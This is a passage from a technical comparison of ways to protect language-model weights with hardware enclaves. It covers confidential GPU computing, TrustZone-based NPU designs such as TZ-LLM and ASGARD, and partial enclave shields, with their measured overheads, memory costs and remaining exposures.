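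The measured overhead varies widely with batch size and prompt length. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on an H200, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. With 128 tokens of input and 128 of output, the throughput overhead was 62.8 percent for one request at a time and 35.0 percent for batches of 64. The overhead on the time to the first token fell from 38.3 percent for 32-token prompts to 11.2 percent for 1,024-token prompts.

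Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found an overhead of about 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200, but only with well-configured software. With standard software, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput, partly because each instruction from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with 181 such instructions per token step, encryption made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one reduced this to 1.04 times.

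The large gap between the two papers is therefore probably due more to software than to GPU generation. The overhead Schambach and colleagues report shrinks as batches grow, as it would if each step added a fixed delay, and Chrapek and colleagues earlier measured a loss of only 4 to 8 percent on a GPU enclave.

Confidential mode still adds some overhead on a well-configured B200 system. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower because the GPUs encrypt the data they exchange. Copying data from the CPU to the GPU ran at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6, which slows model loading but has little effect once the weights are loaded. Confidential mode also reserves 700 MB of GPU memory, a small part of the 183 GB that programs can use.

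Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the design was secure. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of the software that manages the virtual machines may be able to open a command line inside one and read its secrets. Their system releases decryption keys only to the approved program and disables memory dumps, with no measurable further slowdown.

Phones, laptops and consumer graphics cards lack this feature, so it can't protect a model that ships inside a phone app. It suits a company that runs a vendor's model in its own data centre.

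### Compared with a grouped shield

| Design | Hardware needed | Trusted code | Speed | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped shield | CPU enclave with room for the shielded weights | Shielded layers and activation functions | About 30% more prompt time for one of Llama-2-7B's 32 feed-forward blocks (estimate) | Offloaded weights and any unmasked boundary values |
| Amulet | CPU enclave and an ordinary GPU | Code that creates and removes masks | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected latency, plus preparation | Masked weights and the matrices that appear to unmask them |
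| TZ-LLM | TrustZone chip that can switch its NPU to the secure world | Secure operating system, inference program, small NPU driver | First token 5.2 to 28.3% later on realistic tasks, later tokens 1.3 to 4.9% slower | Matrix sizes, job timing, physical attacks |
| ASGARD | Arm chip with a hypervisor and control over the NPU's memory access | Hypervisor, secure-world software, 17.4 MB virtual machine | 2.01% more latency on MobileNetV1 | Interrupt tampering, physical attacks |
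| Confidential GPU | Recent server CPU and GPU | Virtual machine, model software, GPU driver and firmware | 1 to 3% slower on a well-configured B200 | Administrator access, side channels |

A vendor who can use the accelerator inside an enclave has little reason to choose a partial shield. SecureInfer, a partial shield, ran at about half the speed of an unprotected GPU. ASGARD and TZ-LLM protect every layer. When ASGARD grouped the unsupported operations, it added at most about 6 percent to the latency of the six models that Moon and colleagues tested. TZ-LLM generated tokens at most 4.9 percent more slowly, but its first token took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer on realistic tasks. Both designs work with the vendor's finished model, while TEESlice requires the vendor to train a new one.

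The full-enclave designs require more trusted code, and a serious bug in that code could expose the whole model. A similar bug in a grouped shield would expose only the shielded layers, but the device's owner may already have the rest. Memory can be a stronger argument for grouping. A 4-bit feed-forward block of Llama-2-7B takes 68 MB, while TZ-LLM needs 7.9 GB for Llama-3-8B's weights, and other apps can't use that memory while the model runs.

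Most app vendors would need the device manufacturer's help to use TZ-LLM or ASGARD, because TZ-LLM changes the secure operating system and ASGARD changes the hypervisor, which usually only the manufacturer can do. A vendor without that help can still use a grouped shield if the phone allows third-party code in its enclave, but the grouped shield is slower and exposes whatever runs outside the enclave.
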